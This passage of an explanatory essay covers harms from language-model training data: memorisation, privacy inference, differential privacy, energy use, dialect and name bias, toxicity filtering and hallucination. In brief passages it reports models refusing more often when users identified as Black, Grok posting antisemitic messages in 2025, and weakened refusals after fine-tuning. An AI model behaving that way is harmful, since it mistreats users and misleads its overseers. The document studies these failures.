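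John Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can only be memorised. Capacity came to about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure is better understood as a ceiling on storage than as an amount that models "leak", which is how Chen and colleagues describe it.

If the figure holds for larger models, one with 32 billion parameters could store about 115 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. The Olmo 3 mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, so this is about a fiftieth of a bit per token, far too little to store most of the text. A model can memorise some books almost in full only because it memorises almost none of the exact text of most other documents.

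Courts have begun to consider whether a model that has stored a text is itself a copy of it. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts could make the models reproduce them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. The courts had different evidence, which explains why their rulings appear to conflict.

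### Inferring what nobody wrote down

A model can also reveal private information about someone who isn't in its training data. Suppose someone writes on a forum that they always get stuck waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work. A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane, and drivers associate it with Melbourne. A model trained on enough text about traffic rules can infer that the writer is probably in that city.

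Robin Staab and colleagues used an example like this in 2023, when they tested whether models could guess personal traits, including location, income and sex, from 520 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of having people do it. Removing names and places with standard anonymisation software did not help much, because the remaining clues were ordinary remarks.

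Researchers have since used models to identify people, not only to guess their traits. In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues matched pseudonymous accounts to real people or to the same person's other accounts. In their best setting, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none of the true matches.

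The two kinds of privacy loss have different origins:

| | Leak | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the model needs | A record of the person in its training data | General knowledge, plus something the person wrote |
| Would deleting the person's record help? | Yes, if every copy goes | No |
| Who is exposed | People whose details someone published | Anyone who writes online or to a chatbot |
| If the output is false | It is a false statement about the person | It can still do harm if someone believes it |

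Weidinger and colleagues had already made the last point in 2022, writing that a wrong guess about someone's sexual orientation can lead to discrimination just as a right one can. They labelled inference an "anticipated" risk, but that label was out of date little more than a year later.

The knowledge a model uses to infer personal details comes from harmless training data, such as pages about Melbourne's traffic, which no developer would delete. Prevention therefore has to happen when the model is in use, for example by having it refuse requests to profile a stranger. Such measures don't stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

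### Deduplication, redaction and differential privacy

Repetition makes models more likely to memorise text, so removing duplicates from the training data is the easiest defence against leaks. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that one 61-word passage occurred more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained on a deduplicated version emitted memorised text about a tenth as often and predicted other text at least as well. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training set about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy.

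Most developers now deduplicate their training data, but some, including the Olmo 3 team, then repeat their best sources because good text is scarce. Removing identical pages also does little to stop a model from memorising a famous book that thousands of different pages quote.

Redaction removes private details from the training data. Software finds email addresses and phone numbers easily because they have a fixed form, but it has much more trouble with a sentence that mentions the only dentist in a named village and her recent operation. Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that when they removed some people's details and retrained a model, it could begin to reproduce other people's details that it had not reproduced before. A request to delete one person's data may therefore make someone else's easier to extract. The study used small models, and the size of the effect in commercial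 models is unknown.

Neither method comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy does. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and a training procedure M that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of models it might produce,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. At ε = 2, the limit is a factor of e^ε, or about 7.4. If training without a person's record would produce a model that recites their phone number one time in a million, training with it can raise this to at most about 7.4 times in a million, plus δ.

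Developers get this guarantee by changing how the model learns. At each training step, they calculate separately how each example would change the parameters, shrink any change above a fixed size, add the changes together and then add random noise. The size limit keeps any single example from changing the parameters much, and the noise hides its remaining effect. But the noise also hides real but rare patterns, such as facts that appear in only a few documents.

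In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether differential privacy could work for training a model from scratch on large web datasets. Google answered part of that question in September 2025 with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with ε = 2. When Google's researchers prompted it with the beginnings of training passages, they detected no memorisation. It scored about 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against about 40% for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. The gap was much smaller on BoolQ, which supplies a passage and asks a yes-or-no question about it, where VaultGemma scored 62% and Gemma 3 scored 63%. Google compared VaultGemma's overall quality to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

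The two models also differ in their data and training method, so privacy does not explain the whole gap. But the loss is largest where a model has to recall particular facts, as one would expect. A company selling a general assistant would struggle to accept that loss, while a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on patient notes for one narrow skill might not mind.

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee treats each stretch of 1,024 tokens as a record, rather than each person. If someone's address occurs in ten such stretches, the combined limit is ε = 20, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 485 million and so offers almost no protection. Differential privacy therefore depends on good deduplication. It also does not stop a model from inferring personal details about someone, such as where they live, because the model can still learn from thousands of drivers where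 people make hook turns.

### Energy, jobs and access

In the last of the DeepMind risk areas, the amount of data matters more than its content. A common approximation for the computation needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is the number of arithmetic operations. For each token, the model needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and about twice as much work again to calculate how the parameters should change.

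By the formula, training a model with 32 billion parameters on 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 700 watts, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do, would need about 790,000 hours and use about 550 megawatt-hours of electricity before cooling. Halving the data would halve the electricity used, so a developer that removes duplicates also saves energy, unless it uses the saved energy to train a bigger model.

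Using the model takes about 2N operations per token. Total computation for use overtakes that for training once the model has processed 17.7 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. At 100 million answers a day of 500 tokens each, that takes just under a year. It is likely to happen sooner in practice, because chips run less efficiently when generating one token at a time. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. At that rate, 100 million prompts a day would use 24 megawatt-hours daily and match the energy used in training in a little over three weeks. Gemini is a different model, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with older claims from Amazon and Nvidia, cited by Weidinger and colleagues, that 80–90% of machine learning computation went on running models.

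The amount of carbon released depends on the power supply, how many people use the product, and what they use it for. Weidinger and colleagues expected the indirect effects, such as changes in what people buy and do, to outweigh the direct ones and to be harder to measure. They also warned that efficiency gains may lead to more use.

Job losses depend still less on the collected text. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues thought widespread unemployment unlikely in the short to medium term and worried more about low pay and monotonous work. The first good data is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found in American payroll records that, since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in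 Denmark. The two studies covered different countries and groups, and models have improved a great deal since either was finished.

Training data has some influence on which jobs are at risk. A developer that pays accountants to reproduce their daily tasks is choosing to make its model better at accountancy. The influence is clearer in creative work. Weidinger and colleagues worried that a model could write a credible substitute for an author's work without copying a sentence, and so without infringing copyright. They cited GPT-2's stories in the style of Terry Pratchett. Authors now make much the same complaint in court, where it is called market dilution. Deduplication and differential privacy do little to protect them, because those methods still allow a model to learn patterns spread over many pages, such as an author's style.

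Apart from language coverage, unequal access depends mainly on deployment, including which countries a company sells in. For example, a farmer without broadband gets no benefit from a chatbot, however well its developer chose the training text.

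## Discrimination, toxic language and unequal performance

Weidinger and colleagues trace stereotypes, toxic language, exclusionary norms and poor language coverage largely to the choice of training text. A model repeats stereotypes and insults because the developer included text that contains them, but it answers badly in Javanese because the developer left out Javanese text or never had enough of it. Deleting text to fix one problem can therefore make another worse, and some widely used filters have this effect.

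### Stereotypes in the text

In the earlier nurse example, the model learned to give "she" a probability of 0.8 because "she" came next in 80% of cases. It picked up an assumption about nurses without any fault in its training.

The best-known early measurement concerns religion. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to" 100 times. It produced "terrorist" in 23% of the runs. GPT-3 did not link any of the five other religious groups they tested to a single stereotype as often.

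In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar association in the text itself. They put 294,000 questions with no correct answer to a model trained on C4, the public web dataset. One example was whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. Among 15 ethnicities, "Jewish" received some of the model's most favourable answers and "Arab" some of its least favourable. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's. Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that the text caused the bias.

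In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models, from the first steps of pretraining to the finished chatbot. Their tests use pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as one saying that Italy is full of lazy people and one saying that it is full of diligent people. The bias score measures how often the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was still learning basic language skills.

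To connect the scores to the text, the team used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by coincidence:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If "Italy" occurs in 1% of passages and "lazy" in 2%, both would appear in 0.02% of passages by chance. If they appear together in 0.04%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 2, or about 0.69. Yahia and colleagues subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from that of "Italy" and "lazy", did the same for the other pairs, and compared the results with the models' preferences. The two were unrelated before training. From step 2,000 through the later stages of training, the models tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when the association was stronger in the text.

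That is good evidence that models absorb stereotypes from ordinary word patterns, though it is a correlation. The results were less clear when the team tested the effect of changing the data, using the one-billion-parameter models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained on 25 different datasets. Leaving out Reddit brought gender bias closer to neutral on both tests but moved racial bias in opposite directions on the two. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages raised the overall score on one test by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

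Bias also varies with the random seed used in training. Ten models trained on the same data with different seeds differed by up to 19 points on stereotypes about physical appearance, though by only 4 points overall. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to act during pretraining rather than afterwards. Their results support this but do not identify a dataset that reliably reduces bias.

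### How word choice turns 80% into 100%

A probability of 0.8 does not yet settle what users read. If the software draws words at random according to the model's probabilities, about 80 of 100 stories about a nurse will use "she", as in the training text. But many products adjust the draw to make the output more predictable. The usual control is temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

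share of "she" = 0.8^(1/T) / (0.8^(1/T) + 0.2^(1/T))

| Temperature | Share of stories with "she" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.7 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 99% |
| 0 (always the likeliest word) | 100% |

At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so it never calls a nurse "he", even though a fifth of the nurses in its training examples were male. Top-p sampling can have the same effect. It keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their probabilities reach a set total. If that total is 0.75, "she", with a probability of 0.8, is enough on its own and "he" never appears. The model favours "she" because of its training text, but a setting in the product removes the remaining 20%.

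Jieyu Zhao and colleagues measured this amplification in 2017 in a system that labels pictures. Women were the cooks in about two-thirds of its training pictures of cooking, and the system labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of new ones. In language models, preference training can concentrate probability on fewer words before one is sampled. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that training on human feedback made a model's answers much less varied than ordinary fine-tuning did. A chatbot might therefore give "she" a probability of 0.99 even if its base model gave it 0.8.

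Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. At T = 2 the share of "she" falls to 67%, but every other word in the story also becomes more random.

### Prejudice that preference training leaves behind

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Linguists have long studied attitudes to dialects by playing people recordings of the same message in two dialects and asking what they think of the speaker. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to text.

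One of the researchers' sources was a set of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities each model assigned to different adjectives. They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

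For GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly linked to the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the top five included "intelligent" and "brilliant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any psychologists had recorded from Americans in studies since 1933.

Hofmann and colleagues also had the models make hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. Given only a defendant's statement, they convicted in 68.7% of cases when it was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Courts consider more evidence than this, so the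 results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but not how much it would matter in a real case.

To test the effect of human feedback, the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 and rated the top five adjectives for favourability, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
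| Shown text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first row changed a lot, while the change in the second is small enough to be chance. Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers know about open racism and train against it, but have no measures against the covert kind. A person comparing two answers will mark down an insult about Black people but will hardly ever see the same message judged in two dialects, so the preference data contains little information about how those judgments differ. However, OpenAI changed more than the feedback between these two models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of feedback.

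Research on religious bias supports the same conclusion. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the tests on InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. Prompts that mentioned Muslims now produced few violent completions, but prompts that used common Muslim names instead produced several times as many. The later ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT with both kinds of prompt.

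Preference training may also add its own bias. Many developers train a reward model on people's choices, then use it instead of people to judge responses. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on African American English than on standard English, often scored it lower, and steered conversations towards standard English even when the user wrote in the dialect.

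Yahia and colleagues disrupted a model's internal representation of the group mentioned in a sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored parts of its internal activity. In the finished chatbot, activity copied from the base model brought the preference back about as well as the chatbot's own activity did. Post-training had strengthened some stereotypes and weakened others, but it had mostly left the underlying mechanism unchanged. The models tested had at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

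In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model) rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three favoured standard English. The gap grew when the model saw both versions together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank candidates is asking for this kind of comparison.

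Telling the model which tweet was in which dialect widened the gap further in side-by-side ratings by DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. If preference training suppresses open prejudice, the gap should have narrowed, but the two studies tested open prejudice differently. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as people, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and asked about the tweet. A model could have learned to praise a group and still rate its members' writing lower.

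The largest gaps were in how articulate, coherent and sophisticated the tweets seemed, which depends partly on how formal the writing is. Formality cannot fully explain the gaps, however, because Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models rated any non-standard text lower and found that this did not account for their results.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Llama to give each dialect tweet the score it had given its translation. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half the traits and widened for others. The results were even less consistent in side-by-side ratings.

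### Hiring and medicine

Names also signal race and sex, and newer models appear to respond to them quite differently from older ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American job adverts. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typically White or typically Black. The models answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

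GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. A large field experiment with real employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most of the later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

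Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected a bias from the pretraining text and then became more precise. That is plausible, but they did not test any base models, and companies changed their training data over the same years. They also ran every model at a temperature of zero, which can exaggerate or hide a gap. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 for one name and 0.48 for the other, it accepts the first and rejects the second every time. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.75, it accepts both every time, so the results show no difference.

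Other screening software may behave differently. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an audit by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan in which models favoured CVs with White-associated names in 85% of tests. Those models score how closely a CV matches a job description and do not converse, so they had not had the preference training that chatbots get. The result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' explanation but does not prove it.

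Developers know about experiments that vary applicants' names, which economists have run for more than 20 years, and may well train models to pass them. A model that passes could still mark down an applicant whose covering letter is in African American English.

In medicine, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They recommended scans such as MRI more often for patients with high incomes. A simple test for hostility would miss some of this unequal treatment, because an extra assessment can look like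 extra care, but unnecessary procedures carry risks.

### Toxic language in the text

A model can produce insults and threats because people write them online, and it can do so even when nobody asks for them. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 and other models 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and sampled 25 continuations of each. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for about 48% of the non-toxic openings.

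The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 can be high even when each continuation is rarely toxic. If each had the same 2.6% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.974²⁵, or about 48%. A product with millions of users generates far more than 25 continuations, so even a low rate would produce many toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues tried further training on non-toxic pages and several ways of steering generation, but every method left some toxic output.

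Current chatbots seldom insult anyone unprompted because later training has made such replies improbable, but they can still write them. In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. The company blamed new instructions, live for 16 hours, under which Grok was not to fear offending people who are "politically correct" and was to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. By xAI's account, the underlying model had not changed. The instructions and the users' posts triggered the behaviour, but the model had learned the vocabulary from its training text.

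### Norms that leave people out

Suppose 95% of the pages in the training data that mention a family describe a married couple with children. None of these pages is offensive on its own, so a toxicity filter has no reason to remove any of them. But a model that always gives the most likely answer will describe every family that way, and a single parent who asks for a bedtime story may never get one about a household like theirs.

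Weidinger and colleagues call the burden on people who have to keep correcting such assumptions a "psychological tax". They also worry that a model learns the usage of the years its training text comes from, which can become outdated. "Queer", for instance, was a slur before the people it targeted adopted it for themselves. A model that treats the word as an insult can censor the people it was meant to protect.

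The evidence for this risk is weaker than for stereotypes. The 2022 taxonomy relies on a finding that GPT-3 tended to give common answers where a rare one was right, such as "America" instead of Keetmanshoop, a town in Namibia. This shows how a model can miss rare answers, but a factual error about a place is little evidence of how the model treats people.

No particular documents cause the problem, so the remedies add training data instead of removing it. A developer can collect more text by and about the missing groups or fine-tune on chosen answers. Weidinger and colleagues mention training a model to respond to "What makes a person beautiful?" by saying that beauty is subjective. Someone has to choose these answers, and people disagree about families at least as much as they do about beauty.

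### Too little text from a language or dialect

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public training sets for African American English. In general-purpose sets, software identified the dialect in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. Black Americans make up about 13% of the US population, although not all of them speak the dialect.

The true shares may be lower still. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of the dialect in only 23% of the documents that the software rated at least 90% likely to be in it. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Some of the genuine examples were song lyrics, and some posts in the style of the dialect came from companies' social media accounts. Deas and colleagues estimate that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, though their three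 judges seldom agreed on which ones (kappa was 0.19). A model trained on such text could learn a caricature of the dialect.

The same shortage affects whole languages. English makes up more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl and Hindi about 0.2%, although Hindi has some 600 million speakers. Weidinger and colleagues point out that data is especially scarce for languages whose speakers can also use a product in English. This gives companies little reason to collect the data and speakers little reason to stop using English.

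Tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, adds to the disadvantage. A typical tokeniser starts from single bytes, the basic units of computer storage. It finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats this until it has perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 units. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay split into several. Gujarati also needs more merges to form a word, because each letter takes three bytes to store and an English letter takes only one.

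In 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies usually charge by the token, and a model can process only a limited number at once, so speakers of some languages paid more and could submit only shorter documents. OpenAI reduced the problem in 2024 with a new tokeniser for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's example, a sentence went from 145 tokens to 33 in Gujarati and from 27 to 24 in English, which cut the ratio between the two languages from 5.4 to 1.4.

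A better tokeniser makes a language cheaper to use, but it can't supply facts and phrases that the training text lacks. Weihao Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 exam questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24.3 percentage points between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. The best models do better. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model scored about 91% in Spanish and 81% in Yoruba on another translated exam, which means it got about twice as many questions wrong in Yoruba.

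Translated exams probably understate the problem. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in 2024 that 28% of the questions in the most widely used exam depend on culturally specific knowledge, most of it Western. A model that scores well in Yoruba on questions about American law may still do poorly on questions about Nigeria.

Even without a shortage of training text, a model can have the relevant knowledge but use it less well for some users. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered the same English questions less accurately when a short biography presented the user as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States.

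Haq and Saldías tested two newer open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, by asking for one-sentence completions on topics such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the user wrote in African American English without mentioning race, they hardly ever refused, but their answers were more negative in tone. Haq and Saldías suspect that safety training has made the models react to identity words. They wrote the dialect instructions themselves, with an AI model's help, so real speakers might get different results.

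### What filters throw away

One remedy for toxic text is to delete it before training. C4 excludes every page that contains any word on a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that kept those pages.

| Likely variety of English | Share of documents the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
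| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Only about 31% of the pages removed by the word list were mainly sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. In a sample of removed pages that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage. Filtering by word list also ignores who is speaking, even though some Black speakers use a reclaimed slur as an ordinary word among friends.

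Modern filters are more sophisticated but still have this problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality and found that most were more likely to keep standard English than African American English, particularly in social media posts and lyrics. African American English made up 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a dataset that keeps only highly educational pages. That filter works as its designers intended, since few people write textbooks in African American English, but a model trained mainly on such pages will have very little training text in a dialect that millions of people speak.

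In 2021, Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on C4 after removing pages with high toxicity scores. The models produced less toxic text, but they became worse at predicting text in general, and more so for text about marginalised groups or in African American English. After strong detoxification, human raters judged much of the text that the scoring software still flagged as toxic to be harmless. Often this text simply mentioned a minority. Filtering until the score reached zero would therefore mostly delete mentions of those groups.

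### Whether to keep some toxic text

Filtering may also make a model harder to control later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the one-billion-parameter Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%.

As expected, base models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic, but they were also easier to detoxify. The researchers used steering, which finds the internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text and pushes the model away from that activity as it writes. The figures below are average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts.

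| | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| After weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| After strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity also disrupts those concepts. With more toxic examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected toxicity more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none.

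The strong steering that produced the score of 2.6 also made that model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Weak steering had almost no such effect. Above 10%, toxicity after steering began to rise again. The models with 4chan text also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion, which may have helped them a little.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue for intervening early, because later training tends to hide harmful behaviour without removing it. They scored web pages for harmfulness, starting at 0 (safe), and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of these pages. After they fine-tuned each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, almost all of the models refused. Differences between the models appeared after further, harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics,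 which weakened the refusals.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages, plus rewritten versions of moderately unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the worst pages | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Adding a special marker to unsafe passages and steering the model away from text likely to lead to that marker reduced the figure to about 8%.

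Both papers found drawbacks to deleting harmful text from training data, although one defends bad data and the other calls for safer data. Models trained only on clean text were harder to detoxify in the first experiment and easier to misuse in the second. Li and colleagues left the harmful text raw and relied on later methods to suppress what the model learned from it, whereas Maini and colleagues had another model rewrite it, for example turning a postcard of a lynching into a parent's explanation of racism to a child.

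Li and colleagues scored how offensive a continuation was, while Maini and colleagues counted how often a model complied with a harmful request. Polite instructions for fraud would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Neither team compared raw and rewritten text in the same experiment, so it is unclear which works better for a given model. Both used small models, and 10% is a far larger share of abuse than in a normal web crawl. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

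Even a perfectly clean dataset might not make a model safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models can combine harmless pieces of training text into unsafe behaviour, and proposes inserting regular reflections on safety into the pretraining text. This proposal is similar to Maini and colleagues' lessons.

Developers still filter pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining text of Beam, a recent language model. Beam's developers then trained a separate copy of the model on safety and used that copy as one of two teachers for the final version. Removing personal information protects privacy, which these experiments do not address. The case for deleting insults and slurs is weaker and depends on what the developer plans to do after pretraining.

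## False and misleading answers

A toxicity filter can at least search for slurs. A false statement may differ from a true one by a single digit, so a developer cannot delete the false statements from a training set without already knowing which ones they are. Even deleting them all would not stop models from inventing new ones. Researchers call a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. At least five different causes could explain why the chatbot in the earlier example gave a parent the wrong dose of a painkiller:

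| Cause | How it could lead to the wrong dose | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| False or outdated text | Many web pages repeat a dose that doctors no longer recommend | Better or newer training text |
| Rare facts | The right dose appears on only one or two pages | More text about the medicine, or retrieval |
| Errors despite clean text | Every page is right, but the model attaches one medicine's dose to another | Retrieval, or admitting ignorance |
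| Training that rewards guessing | The model is unsure, but training favoured a definite number | Different scoring in training and tests |
| Bad retrieval | The chatbot looks up a leaflet for adults | Better search and better checking of sources |

### Copied misconceptions and outdated facts

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Probably nothing happens, though many people believe it causes arthritis. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. This fits the training objective, since a larger model is better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

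Those results are out of date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that the large improvement came after training on human feedback. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

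It is hard to say how many misconceptions current models repeat. The TruthfulQA questions have been online for five years, so newer models may have trained on them. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja also showed in 2025 that a few simple rules are enough to answer 79.6% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without reading the question. Famous myths are probably the easiest kind of false text to correct, because many web articles debunk them and raters recognise them. If everyone copies an error and nobody points it out, the training text won't contain a correction and raters won't know to make one.

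Other statements in the training data were true when written but have since become false. A model's cut-off date, after which it has no training text, is only a rough guide to how current its knowledge is. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's knowledge of a source often matched an older version than the cut-off date implied, partly because new Common Crawl snapshots contain many old pages. If a country changed its prime minister a month before the cut-off, the training data will contain more pages about the previous prime minister than about the new one.

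### Facts that appear in few documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found the link mentioned earlier between a model's accuracy and how often the relevant names appear together. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted a training document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. These counts are approximate, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

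Questions about rare facts don't seem to be inherently harder. When people answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them, they did best on the ones with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained a second model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Those documents made up about 30% of the dataset. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few, because the first had done badly on those too.

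Neither more data nor bigger models looked like a practical way to improve answers about rare facts. Facts that were rare in one dataset were also rare in the others, so another web crawl would probably add little. The researchers extrapolated from BLOOM's results and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts.

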